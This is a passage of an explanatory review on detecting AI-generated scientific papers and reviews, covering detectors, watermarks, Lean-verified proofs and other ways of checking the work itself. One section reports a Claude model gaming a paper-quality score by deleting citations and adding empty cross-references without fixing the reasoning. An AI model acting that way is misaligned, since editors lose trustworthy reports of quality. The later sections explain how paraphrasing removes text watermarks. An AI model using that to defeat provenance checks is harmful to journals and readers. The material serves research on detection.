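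Translating a review with a language model caused similar errors, but corrections like those from the grammar checker Grammarly did not. When the prompt included the paper under review, or lacked an instruction to preserve the content, the model sometimes added points of its own, and detectors flagged the result more often.

It isn't always clear whether a text should count as AI-generated. In one dataset that Desai and colleagues used, a text counts as AI prose even when a model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing.

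Huang and colleagues trained another version of their detector to classify text as human-written, AI-polished or AI-generated. It labelled at most 3% of Saha and colleagues' AI-polished reviews as AI-generated. When they ran it on recent arXiv papers, it labelled up to 31.1% of a month's text as AI-generated, but never more than 1.1% as AI-polished.

If that is right, most of the detectable AI wording on arXiv goes well beyond polishing, and provenance would separate honest authors from slop authors better than one might fear. But when the detector worked from extracted text, it misclassified about a third of polished prose and two-thirds of polished proofs as human writing, so it would miss a lot of light editing. Its training examples of polishing also came from a single prompt, which may not resemble what researchers ask for.

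### Estimating the AI share of a whole literature

Measuring how much of a literature is AI-written is easier than judging one paper, because the overall estimate can correct for the detector's error rates. Real estimates combine many words, but one word can illustrate the method. Suppose the word "pivotal" appears in 2% of human abstracts and 12% of AI abstracts, and 5% of this year's abstracts contain it. Then about 30% of this year's abstracts are AI-written, since 30% of 12% plus 70% of 2% is 5%. An editor who treated the word as proof of AI writing would still be wrong about 28% of the abstracts that contain it.

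A similar calculation corrects the results of a detector. If it flags a share $q$ of papers, with a false-positive rate $f$ and a detection rate $d$, then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

Researchers can measure $f$ on papers from before ChatGPT, but they have no equally good way to measure $d$, because nobody knows exactly which models and prompts authors use.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) used both approaches to check arXiv's claim that AI text was especially common in computer science review articles. The study sampled up to 500 titles and abstracts a month in each of four fields from 2020 to 2025. It estimated the AI share from the adjectives in the whole collection, and separately ran Pangram on 100 papers a month. Before correction, the adjective method put the AI share of computer science reviews from before ChatGPT at 13.1%, so its estimates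 needed correcting. Pangram flagged none of the papers from that period.

| Computer science papers, 2025 | Adjective method, corrected | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 28.2% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 18.9% | 23.3% |

The methods disagree about the level, but both found a higher rate of AI writing in review papers than in other papers. Other papers are so much more numerous, though, that Elazar and Antoniak estimate they include almost six times as many AI-written papers. The study covers only papers that arXiv accepted, so it doesn't count any slop that moderators rejected.

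### Whole papers and the puzzle of mathematics

An abstract may not represent the paper. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, and it flagged only 57.9% of them. They didn't run it on the full text of papers whose abstracts weren't flagged, so this check could only lower their estimate.

unslop (2026), a company that offers an AI-text detector, reports the opposite problem: it has seen papers score under 20% on the abstract and over 70% on the body. It therefore scanned the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers. It has an interest in the result, because the write-up promotes its detector, though it says it makes no money from it. The design is careful nonetheless. It used the first version of each paper, so that later revisions couldn't add AI text to an old paper, and set the threshold so that it flagged 0.4% of 2,000 papers from 2021 and 2022.

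At that threshold, it flagged about 32% of papers in the most recent full quarter, down from a peak of nearly 39% in early 2026. By its own measurements, the detector catches 85% of AI academic text. If that holds for the papers in the scan, the formula above puts the true share at about 37%. The share among all new arXiv papers is probably higher, because the scan took equal numbers of papers from ten fields and so seems to give astrophysics as much weight as computer science, which is a much larger part of arXiv.

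Over the year to July 2026, the scan flagged 65% of papers in computer science, 56% in quantitative biology, 11% in astrophysics and 0.7% in mathematics. unslop warns that the scan may be missing cases in mathematics, because little prose remains once its software removes the equations.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that it does. Their detector, which can read formulas, flagged 23.1% of prose passages and 17.6% of proofs from mathematics papers submitted in August 2026, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The two measurements aren't fully comparable, since one scores whole papers and the other scores single passages from papers with proofs, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

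### AI-written peer reviews

Pangram Labs has also applied its detector to peer reviews, and reported that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. The conference allowed reviewers to polish their text with AI but not to generate the content with it. Saha and colleagues argue that the figure may be too high because it probably includes reviews that AI only partly wrote.

Polishing alone can't explain much of the 21%. If every reviewer had only polished a review, an error rate of 3.1% would have produced a figure of about 3%. A more serious ambiguity is that some reviewers may have made notes and let a model write them up. Saha and colleagues simulated this with notes averaging 163 words, which models expanded to 679, and Pangram labelled more than nine in ten of the results as AI-written. That label fairly describes the wording, and such reviews would break ICLR's rule, but the 21%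 doesn't show how many reviewers had no opinion of their own about the paper.

### The theoretical limit on detection

All post-hoc detectors depend on AI text differing from human text, and better models might remove the difference. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, by Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, shows how this would limit even the best possible detector.

The limit depends on the total variation distance, $TV$, between human and AI text. $TV$ is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector flags one such set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most $TV$. If $TV$ is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at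 most 21% of AI texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues state the result in terms of AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The curve can't rise more than $TV$ above the false-positive rate, or above 1, so

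$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

At $TV = 0.2$, the limit is $0.5 + 0.2 - 0.02 = 0.68$.

This theorem is sound, but it doesn't give the value of $TV$. Sadasivan and colleagues expected $TV$ to fall as models improved. Their evidence came from a toy language and from GPT-2, a 2019 model whose larger versions produced text closer to human writing on a very simplified measure. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (Ganie, 2025) argues that model text must converge with human text because models are trained to match it.

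That describes only the first stage of training. Companies then train their models further to act as assistants, which gives the models a recognisable style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the most accurate detectors also responded most strongly to this later training. Much of what they detect may therefore be a style that companies add and could remove.

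Recent detection rates also give a lower bound on $TV$. A detector can catch 97% of AI texts and flag almost no human ones only if $TV$ is at least about 0.97 for those texts. After retraining, SnapJudge caught 75% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs, which suggests a $TV$ of at least roughly 0.75 for them. The proofs differed enough from human ones to be detected, so SnapJudge's earlier failure on them came from its training.

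The main theoretical reply is that longer texts are easier to tell apart. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that unless human and AI writing are exactly alike, $TV$ approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. Suppose a model uses a certain sentence pattern 60% of the time and people use it 40% of the time. One sentence gives a $TV$ of 0.2, 25 independent sentences give about 0.69, and 100 give about 0.96. The two results are compatible because the limit applies to whatever length of text the detector receives.

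The hundreds of sentences in a scientific paper aren't independent. If a researcher's writing habits happen to resemble a chatbot's, the resemblance will recur on every page. Saha and colleagues raise the same concern about adding up Pangram's results over the sections of a paper. The proof also applies to the best possible detector, which would know exactly how likely each kind of writer was to produce the text.

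The theorem gives one reason to keep watermarks as well. A watermark is designed to raise $TV$, so someone with the key could still detect it in unedited text if models' ordinary style became indistinguishable from people's.

### Writers whose first language isn't English

The best-known complaint about post-hoc detectors comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. On average, the seven detectors they tested wrongly flagged more than half of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Many detectors at the time treated low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words.

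The recent evidence is reassuring but indirect. On arXiv passages from 2018, 2019 and 2021, Huang and colleagues' detector flagged 0.003% of the prose and 0.008% of the proofs. A large share of arXiv's authors write English as a second language, so a bias close to the size of the old one would have shown up. But these researchers were experienced enough to post a paper, and a student's first manuscript might be flagged more often.

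Part of the problem is now translation. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1's documentation excludes AI translations from the tool's intended use. An editor who runs an AI-translated manuscript through it anyway may get a positive result even though the author wrote every sentence of the original. Checking the original might not resolve the question, because detectors are weaker outside English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 caught only 71% of non-English AI text.

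Judging the ideas separately from the prose might help with translated papers. Desai and colleagues asked models to do this, and GPT-6.1 Sol correctly credited the ideas to a person in 97% of texts that a person had conceived and a model had written or reworded. It recognised the ideas as a model's in only 72% of stories that a model had conceived and people had written in their own words. A research paper's hypothesis may show fewer signs of who conceived it than a story's plot does.

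## The case for checking the work instead of its origin

Even a detector that never made a mistake might not tell an editor what she wants to know. Earp (2026), in *Watermarks are not the solution*, summarises a preprint on this point that he wrote with Julian Savulescu, Udo Schuklenk and Sebastian Porsdam Mann, *AI watermarks do not measure intellectual contribution*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

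1. A perfect watermark test would show that a model influenced some of a paper's wording.
2. It would not show whether the model drafted a passage or edited one that a person wrote, or where the ideas, arguments and evidence came from.
3. Much of the wish to detect AI text in scholarship comes from a concern about how much a person contributed intellectually.
4. The presence of AI wording may correlate poorly with that contribution.

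Perfect detection would therefore leave much of the concern unanswered.

The limits on what a test can show are hard to dispute. Earp and his co-authors are cautious in their empirical claim about correlation, but cases that fit it are easy to find. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) has an author who doesn't write code but chose the question and directed the analysis. Over about three weeks, the author typed 1,718 instructions, questions and decisions in Korean into agent sessions with Claude Code, which wrote the programs and the English text. A perfect test would flag the whole paper, just as it would flag one generated from a one-sentence prompt. Human co-authors already split work this way. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) gives the example of a scientific paper for which one author supplies guidance and ideas and another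 writes the text.

It may be possible to measure contribution more directly. In *Value Over Language Model*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) try to estimate how much of a document a model couldn't have produced from the task description alone. For a news article, their software lists the facts and has a model rebuild the article from them. It then measures how likely a model given only the headline would be to write the rebuilt version. It keeps deleting facts until that version is at least as likely as an article the model wrote from the headline alone, and the score is the share of facts deleted. The median score was 0.7 for human-written articles and 0 for articles the model wrote. Having a model translate the human articles into German or Korean and back changed their scores little. However, Sharma and colleagues tested news, peer reviews and school essays, not research papers, and an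 invented finding would probably score as high as a real one.

Applied to slop, Earp's argument is weakest in its claim about what people care about. A promotion committee may want to know who had the idea, but a preprint moderator mainly wants to know which papers are worth reading, and human contribution is only a rough guide to that.

### Certifying results separately from people

When a journal publishes a paper, it certifies both that the result holds and that a qualified person contributed enough to claim credit for it. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Publication* that journals should now make these judgements separately, because automated research systems can produce sound results with little human contribution.

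Under their proposal, reviewers would first check quality as they do today, regardless of who or what did the work, and reject papers that fail. They would then grade the contribution by asking whether the best automated system available at the time of submission could have produced it:

- Category A: a system could have formulated the problem and done the work from the existing literature.
- Category B: a person had to step in at identifiable points, for instance to notice that an odd result mattered.
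- Category C: the paper framed its problem against the field's consensus, in a way that current systems can't reliably manage.

Suppose a system finds that the link between social media use and depression is weaker among teenagers in some countries than in others. Running the comparison is Category A work. It is Category B work to recognise that the gap might come from how researchers collected the data, because some of those teenagers may be less willing to admit to symptoms. The categories describe the kind of thinking a paper required, not its value, so a large replication study could be Category A and very useful.

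The scheme has the advantage of not depending on authors' honesty. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, in which about 0.1% explicitly disclosed AI use, although 70% of journals had adopted rules requiring disclosure.

As a remedy for slop, though, the scheme has a practical problem, because reviewers can assign a grade only after they have done the work. They review an automated paper for quality as they would any other, then answer several more questions. They also need to know what the best systems can currently do. Lu and colleagues suggest running leading systems on agreed problems and publishing the best results for comparison. They have tried the scheme only in a dry run on two example submissions.

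### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can do a large part of quality review, which could save people much of the time it takes. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use the language Lean. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, but can build on a formalised result wherever it appeared.

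In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with Claude's help, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*. At 17 million lines, the proof is far too long for anyone to referee by reading it. Volunteers nevertheless confirmed it in about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

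1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent comparison tools agreed on this.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

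Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of those programs checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. He used Claude Code to run his checks, which doesn't undermine them because anyone can repeat them.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and congratulated Alpöge without mentioning AI. AI produced the proof, but it is plainly not slop, and a watermark test would not have helped anyone judge it.

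Other AI proofs leave more for people to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics articles, and its models had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Fewer than half came with Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the articles without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, the code for about 38 of the 290 papers that have it doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers claims to settle a question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

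So someone has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. This is much quicker than refereeing the proof, but it requires someone who knows the field, especially if the paper introduces definitions that aren't in Mathlib. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem was worth proving. It would accept a proof that 7,919 is prime, and an agent could produce thousands of correct theorems of no interest to anyone.

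### Reruns, references and links to evidence

For research based on data, the nearest equivalent is a rerun. The author deposits the data, the analysis script and a list of software versions, and the journal runs the script on a clean computer. If the paper reports that people who take a supplement have 34% higher odds of liver disease, the script should print the same figure. A rerun can catch mistyped tables and numbers with no calculation behind them. It can't show that the data are real, because a model can invent a plausible spreadsheet. Reruns work best on data from public surveys, which slop authors favour, because the journal can download its own copy.

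Software can easily check whether a reference exists by looking it up in a bibliographic database and comparing the title, authors and year. This catches invented papers, but it misses real papers that don't support the sentence citing them and sources that the author should have cited.

Checking whether a paper's claims rest on its evidence is harder. Oh and colleagues approached it by scoring papers on six faults:

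- sections, tables and figures that no other section refers to;
- sentences that mostly repeat earlier sections;
- claims with nothing leading up to them;
- citations with no stated relation to other work;
- method diagrams cluttered with experimental details or results;
- tables of results without a single concrete example anywhere in the paper.

Of the 390 AI papers in the study, 143 came from FARS, a system that runs its own experiments and writes them up, and 247 came from Agents4Science 2025, an event that tried out AI authors and reviewers. The study matched each AI paper with a human paper on a similar problem that a leading venue had accepted.

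The simplest measure, a count of the sections, tables and figures that no other section refers to, worked best. It identified the AI paper in 90.5% of pairs. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 65% of the AI papers, compared with 27% for all six measures combined. Because every human paper had already passed review at a leading venue, the measures may reflect quality as much as origin, but that would hardly be a problem for an editor looking for slop.

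The ICLR ratings also support this. As they rose from 2 to 9, the combined score's estimate of how likely a submission was to be AI-written fell from 26% to 12%. The score also separated rejected papers from accepted ones better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025. Three detectors that use only wording did worse than chance in most of those comparisons. This is unsurprising because most of the papers predate ChatGPT, but it shows that predictable wording is a poor guide to weak research.

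A score like this probably wouldn't work for long as a requirement. When Oh and colleagues gave a Claude model the definitions and locations of the faults, it lowered the scores without fixing the reasoning. In one paper, the model removed a repetitive sentence by dropping the four citations in it. In another, it added references to eight sections, tables and figures throughout the conclusion.

Oh and colleagues got better results by having a second model check every changed paragraph against the experiment's output files and code, and undo any unsupported changes. The remaining gap between the AI and human papers was 63% smaller than with the best ordinary revision method. A journal could require a similar check before submission. The check would mean little unless the records were genuine, and signed experiment logs could help show that they are. The method also makes AI papers harder to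 recognise, but the researchers accept this because they think a repaired argument is valuable.

### Who would supply the evidence

A provider can supply evidence only for work that its own model did. If an agent ran the analysis, the software around it already has the script, the software versions and the raw output, and could bundle them with the draft with little extra work. OpenAI did something similar when it released Lean code with some of its mathematics articles. But if a researcher asks a chatbot to write a discussion section, the provider has no evidence to bundle, because it doesn't have her data and may not know that the text is for a paper. Authors can also leave the provider's evidence out of their submissions.

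A journal avoids these problems by putting the duty on authors. A "no code, no review" rule applies whatever model an author used, including an open-weight one, and needs no new law. Compliance is also getting easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that any mathematician with a frontier model subscription can use to verify a paper.

Some honest researchers would still struggle to comply. A hospital team usually can't publish its patients' records, and a journal can't repeat a ten-year field study by rerunning code. Making compliance easier also helps people who mass-produce papers, because an AI agent that writes a paper can package the code too.

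### Papers mined from open datasets

Checking the work does least to stop formulaic health papers. An agent can pick a predictor and an outcome from NHANES, run a regression, find a statistically significant link and write it up. The paper may be worthless and still pass every check, because the data are public, rerunning the code gives identical results, the references exist and every claim matches the output.

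Readers of a paper can't see how many other links the AI agent tested. Suppose it tested 1,000 links, of which 50 were real, and its test had an 80% chance of detecting a real one. It would find about 40 of the real links. At the usual 5% threshold, it would also report about 48 of the 950 false links as real. If it wrote a paper on each finding, rerunning the analyses would reproduce the results of all 88 papers, even though more than half would be wrong.

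The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each link here would need a p-value below 0.00005. A reviewer with one of the papers can't apply it without knowing about the other 999 tests. That information is a kind of provenance, but it concerns the search that led to the paper rather than the text, so a watermark can't supply it.

Barnett and Spick note that the push for open data was partly meant to counter fraud by making research more transparent, and that fraudsters now exploit the data. Some publishers have begun automatically rejecting submissions that use large open datasets. This is easy for the publishers but turns away good studies along with bad ones.

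Barnett and Spick would prefer researchers to register a public protocol before they get access to the data. They recognise that fraudsters could register thousands of analyses, and that anyone who had already downloaded a dataset wouldn't need to request access. They put more hope in reducing the demand for papers. Institutions could stop requiring students to publish unnecessary papers to qualify, and funders could consider a researcher's top five papers instead of the total number.

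Lu and colleagues propose that a Category A paper should claim no more than the system computed. One of their examples is a catalogue that reports the size and statistical power of every comparison without singling any out as biologically important. Someone who ran 10,000 NHANES regressions could publish them all this way, in one table in one paper. Readers could correct for the number of tests, and reviewers would have one manuscript to read instead of hundreds. Few people would choose to do this, presumably because they would get credit for only one paper.

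### What origin can still add

Checking the work takes time that reviewers don't have. Spending four hours on each of arXiv's 42,152 submissions from October 2026 would take about 169,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for roughly a thousand people. A commercial detector would cost about $2.50 per paper, and it can help moderators decide which papers to check first if its results correlate with slop. Earp and his co-authors concede that even imperfect evidence of AI involvement may help investigators look into undisclosed use.

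Schuklenk (2026) argues in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* that editors should judge only the work. Part of his case is that detectors are unreliable, but the best ones are now reliable on unedited text. He proposes that every paper have a guarantor, a named person who vouches for its claims and references and faces professional consequences if they are false.

But he also describes authors who send his journal two or three full-length manuscripts a week on a wide range of topics. Such an author might sign any guarantee a journal asked for, and the journal would have to check the papers to find out whether the guarantees were reliable. The number of manuscripts is itself an easy clue to check about how the author produced them, and an editor would be unwise to ignore it.

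Knowing that a model supplied the ideas can also change what a reviewer looks for. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in natural language processing to examine 50 research documents written by AI: 36 new proposals, four proposals from an earlier study and ten papers from a system called The AI Scientist. They told the experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a method copied directly from one or two earlier papers), and Gupta and Pruthi asked the source papers' authors to verify the high scores. Those authors confirmed that the AI had copied or borrowed heavily from their work without credit in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including cases that nobody could verify, the total was 18 (36%).

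One of the proposals followed a published paper step by step but renamed its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Experts in the earlier study had assessed proposals for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and hadn't spotted the copying.

Automated checks did poorly too. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. A model given both the proposal and its source detected the copying about 89% of the time. When models had to find the source through an academic search engine, the better of the two detected 68.5%. In a smaller test, Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 proposals.

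The study was small, covered one field and used models from 2024, so current models may copy more or less often. It also had no human-written proposals for comparison, and experts looking for plagiarism would probably have found some in those too. But it suggests that reviewers who know a model supplied the idea have good reason to run a search they would otherwise skip.

Readers may also have a right to know about a paper's origin, however good it is. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) warn that chatbot text may echo ideas from sources the author has never encountered. A scientist whose idea resurfaced this way would want to know how it got there. Readers also need someone to answer for mistakes. *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a paper that an AI system drafted about itself under human direction, opens by describing that process and endorses the view that only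 people can be responsible for a paper's correctness and for crediting its sources.

A watermark alone would give these readers very little information. The Scholarly Kitchen's *we can now track ai generated content* (2026) compares this to peer review, since readers who know that an article was reviewed still don't know whether the review was rigorous. The declaration in the Korean study, with its count of sessions and instructions, is far more informative. Few authors write one, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the stigma of disclosure and the lack of any reward for it. Watermarks might help a little, since authors who knew that a journal could test for one would have a reason to disclose first.

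## Whether a watermark survives in a scientific paper

A watermark test gives authors a reason to disclose AI use only if the mark is still in the paper they submit. Much of a scientific paper leaves the model little choice of words, which can weaken the mark, and so can authors' edits to what the model wrote. A European Commission study of marking methods (2026) assesses these problems separately, counting consistent marking across different kinds of text as part of reliability and resilience to editing as part of robustness. It calls the existing techniques promising.

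### Word choice in each part of a paper

A model can't embed a watermark where only one word is right, as with "Obama" after "Barack". This happens much more often in some parts of a paper than in others. The ratings below are rough estimates based on how the schemes work.

| Part of the paper | What the model can choose | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and discussion | Most of the wording and the order of the points | Strong |
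| Methods | Sentence structure, but few of the terms, quantities or stock phrases | Weak to moderate |
| Equations | A symbol when it first appears | Very weak |
| Tables | Some row and column labels | Almost none |
| Code | Comments and variable names | Weak |
| References | Which work to cite | Almost none |

In equations, one free choice fixes many later tokens. Once the model has used $n$ for the sample size, it has to keep using $n$. Similarly, once the model has chosen a real paper to cite, the authors, title, journal and year are fixed. An invented reference would probably carry more of the watermark than a real one, because its title only has to be plausible.

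The file format also affects detection. A detector needs the same tokens in the same order to recompute the scores, but extracting text from a PDF can scramble formulas and split words at the ends of lines. A journal could avoid most of this damage by asking for the author's source file.

### A mathematical passage

The earlier green-list example had 70 free choices in 200 tokens, which gave a $z$ of about 4.0. A passage from a proof might have only 20. If the model writes a green token at 90% of those, that makes 18. Half of the other 180 tokens are green by chance, which makes 90. The total is 108, compared with 100 expected in unmarked text, so

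$$z = \frac{108 - 100}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 1.1$$

About 1 unmarked passage in 8 would score at least this high, so the test can't distinguish a watermarked passage like this from an unmarked one. Even a much looser threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages would catch only about 11% of watermarked passages like this.

The watermark is easier to detect in a longer text. At the same share of free choices, $z$ reaches 4.0 at 2,500 tokens, and a 7,500-token paper would score about 6.9 if the author changed nothing. Dense mathematics therefore wouldn't hide the mark in a long, unedited paper, but it would leave little margin for editing. If the author's changes destroyed the mark at half of the free choices, the score would fall to 3.5, below the threshold.

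Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out how narrow word choice and editing together limit detection. In their analysis, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tokens keep their mark after editing, and $\Delta$ is the chance that the language model picks a word other than the most likely one. In a long text of $n$ tokens, textGrain is detectable only if $\varepsilon\Delta$ is well above about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Aaronson's scheme has an easier condition, that $\varepsilon^2\Delta$ is well above about $1/n$. In a text of 10,000 tokens with $\Delta$ at 5%, textGrain is detectable only if well over 20% of the tokens keep their mark, and Aaronson's scheme only if well over 4.5% do. Far enough below those levels, no test can detect the watermark.

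Like their figures for unedited text, these percentages are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the gap between the schemes to the fixed number of columns in textGrain's table of costs, so preserving variety doesn't make the gap unavoidable. More columns would make heavily edited text easier to detect, but to benefit, OpenAI would need a better detector than its current one, which sums scores.

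### OpenAI's tests of textGrain

At a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Detection was "substantially lower" where the wording was less flexible, as in mathematics, but the text of OpenAI's announcement gives no percentage.

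*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, reports that the detector caught 92% of 400-token passages before any editing. That fell to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

The fall is steep because changing a word also spoils the scores of the next few tokens, which the detector recomputes from the tokens just before them. SynthID-Text uses the four preceding tokens, so a token counts only if it and those four are unchanged. If an author changes 10% of the tokens at random, about 59% still count ($0.9^5$). If she changes 25%, about 24% do. The basic green list uses one preceding token, so 81% and 56% would still count.

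However, the 17% detection rate is a poor guide to an entire paper written by ChatGPT, because a 7,500-token paper is nearly 19 times as long as the test passages. At a 1% false-positive rate, 17% detection corresponds to an average $z$ of about 1.4. If $z$ grew with the square root of length, it would reach about 5.9 for the full paper, which is easy to detect. This is probably too optimistic, because equations and tables add length without adding much evidence. The square-root rule also predicts that OpenAI's 80% detection at 200 tokens would rise to 98% at 400, but OpenAI found 95%. Still, a paper written entirely by a model could probably lose much of its watermark and remain detectable.

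A watermark is harder to detect when the model wrote only one paragraph of the paper. A marked paragraph of 400 tokens, with as many free choices as the first green-list example, has a $z$ of about 5.6 when tested alone. If a person wrote the rest of a 7,500-token paper, the score for the whole paper is only about 1.3. An editor would have to test the paragraphs separately, and changing a few dozen words in a paragraph that short could be enough to hide the mark.

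Newer schemes do better on short, unedited passages. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 paper from the French AI company Mistral, reports detecting 91–95% of 256-token outputs at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. That was a higher detection rate than textGrain or SynthID-Text achieved in Mistral's own comparison. Some of the improvement comes from Mistral's detector, which found more watermarked texts than Meta's detector did when both tested the same output from Meta's TextSeal. So a provider might be able to improve detection without changing how its model generates text.

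As of August, Anthropic had published no comparable figures for Claude, neither a false-positive rate nor the share of marked texts that its test misses (The Next Web, 2026).

### Proofreading, translation and rewriting

When Claude proofreads a manuscript, it writes out the whole text again, but the result may contain almost no watermark. Claude is copying, so at each step one word has nearly all the probability, and the watermarking key has almost no effect on which word is chosen.

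A translated paper carries the watermark throughout because the original determines the meaning but not the exact wording. Claude could translate a single Japanese sentence as "Our results were consistent with previous studies", as "These findings agree with earlier work", or in many other ways, and the watermark key influences the choice at each step. The ideas are still the author's, but the test measures only how the English words relate to the key.

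Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's textGrain technical report, acknowledges this limit in his interview with 樊. Anthropic says summaries are another case where Claude's watermark can appear on someone else's ideas.

Translation can also remove a watermark. If Claude drafts a paper in English and another program translates it into German, none of the words that Claude's key helped choose remain. The German text could carry the second program's watermark, if that program adds one. textGrain can work in languages other than English, but Li told 樊 that OpenAI would have to retune it for Chinese rather than reuse the English settings.

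Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but replacing every word will. It says that whether the text is still AI-generated is then arguable. That doubt is reasonable if a researcher rewrites the draft herself, but much less convincing if another model does, because the new wording is also AI-generated.

Existing watermarks are rarely detectable after a model rewrites the whole text. *SEMFIELD* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) tested this on text from three small models, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Detectors found the green-list and SynthID-Text watermarks in almost every original text, but in only 4% to 11% of the texts after a different model had paraphrased them.

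### The argument that no watermark can resist removal

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that better engineering can't fully solve this problem. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark resists only specified changes, such as a limited number of edits. Their theorem is that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

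1. The person removing the mark can judge whether a changed text is still as good a response to the original request.
2. That person can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long series of them can lead from one good response to practically any other.

The proof starts from the requirement that a test rarely flag unmarked text, which means the texts it does flag must be a small share of all the good responses. Small changes that never lower the quality amount to a random walk among good responses. After enough steps, the text is close to a random pick from all of them, so it almost certainly has no mark. The argument doesn't depend on the watermarking method or on knowing the key, so keeping the detector private doesn't protect the watermark.

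The second assumption fails for text with only one good wording, because the walk has no other good wording to move to. But such text can't carry a watermark either. A provider needs alternative wordings to add a watermark, and largely the same alternatives allow someone else to remove it.

Zhang and colleagues tried their method on three watermarks in news text from Llama 2. The average $z$ fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after, on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to 1. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, so the loss of quality was small. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved, since a model that can write a good response can usually recognise one.

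The first assumption is harder to satisfy for a serious paper than for slop. The theorem requires the final text to be as good as the original, but not to mean the same thing. That is enough for a student who will accept any essay that would get the same grade. A researcher needs the paper to report what she found, and a judge that sees only the text could accept a change from "no association" to "a weak association". She would have to check every altered claim against her data, while someone who needs only a plausible-looking paper could skip the checking.

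Christ, Gunn and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, accept that a sufficiently capable person can remove any watermark, but reply that removal can damage the model's writing if the person knows less about good writing than the model's maker. Their scheme changes an open-weight model's parameters to make each token permanently slightly more or less likely, by a secret random amount. The detector adds up those amounts for the distinct tokens in a text, and needs about 300 tokens. Christ and colleagues prove that removing the watermark from the parameters takes a change nearly $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the one that added it, where $n$ is the size of the vocabulary, and a change that large ruins the writing. In their tests on two small models, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only when the quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

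This result could eventually help with open-weight models, whose users can switch off an ordinary watermark. It is less relevant to a finished manuscript, because the attack that ruined the writing altered the model, and an author can edit the output instead. The proof also assumes that the person trying to remove the watermark has no independent source of equally good text, but anyone with access to another good model has one.

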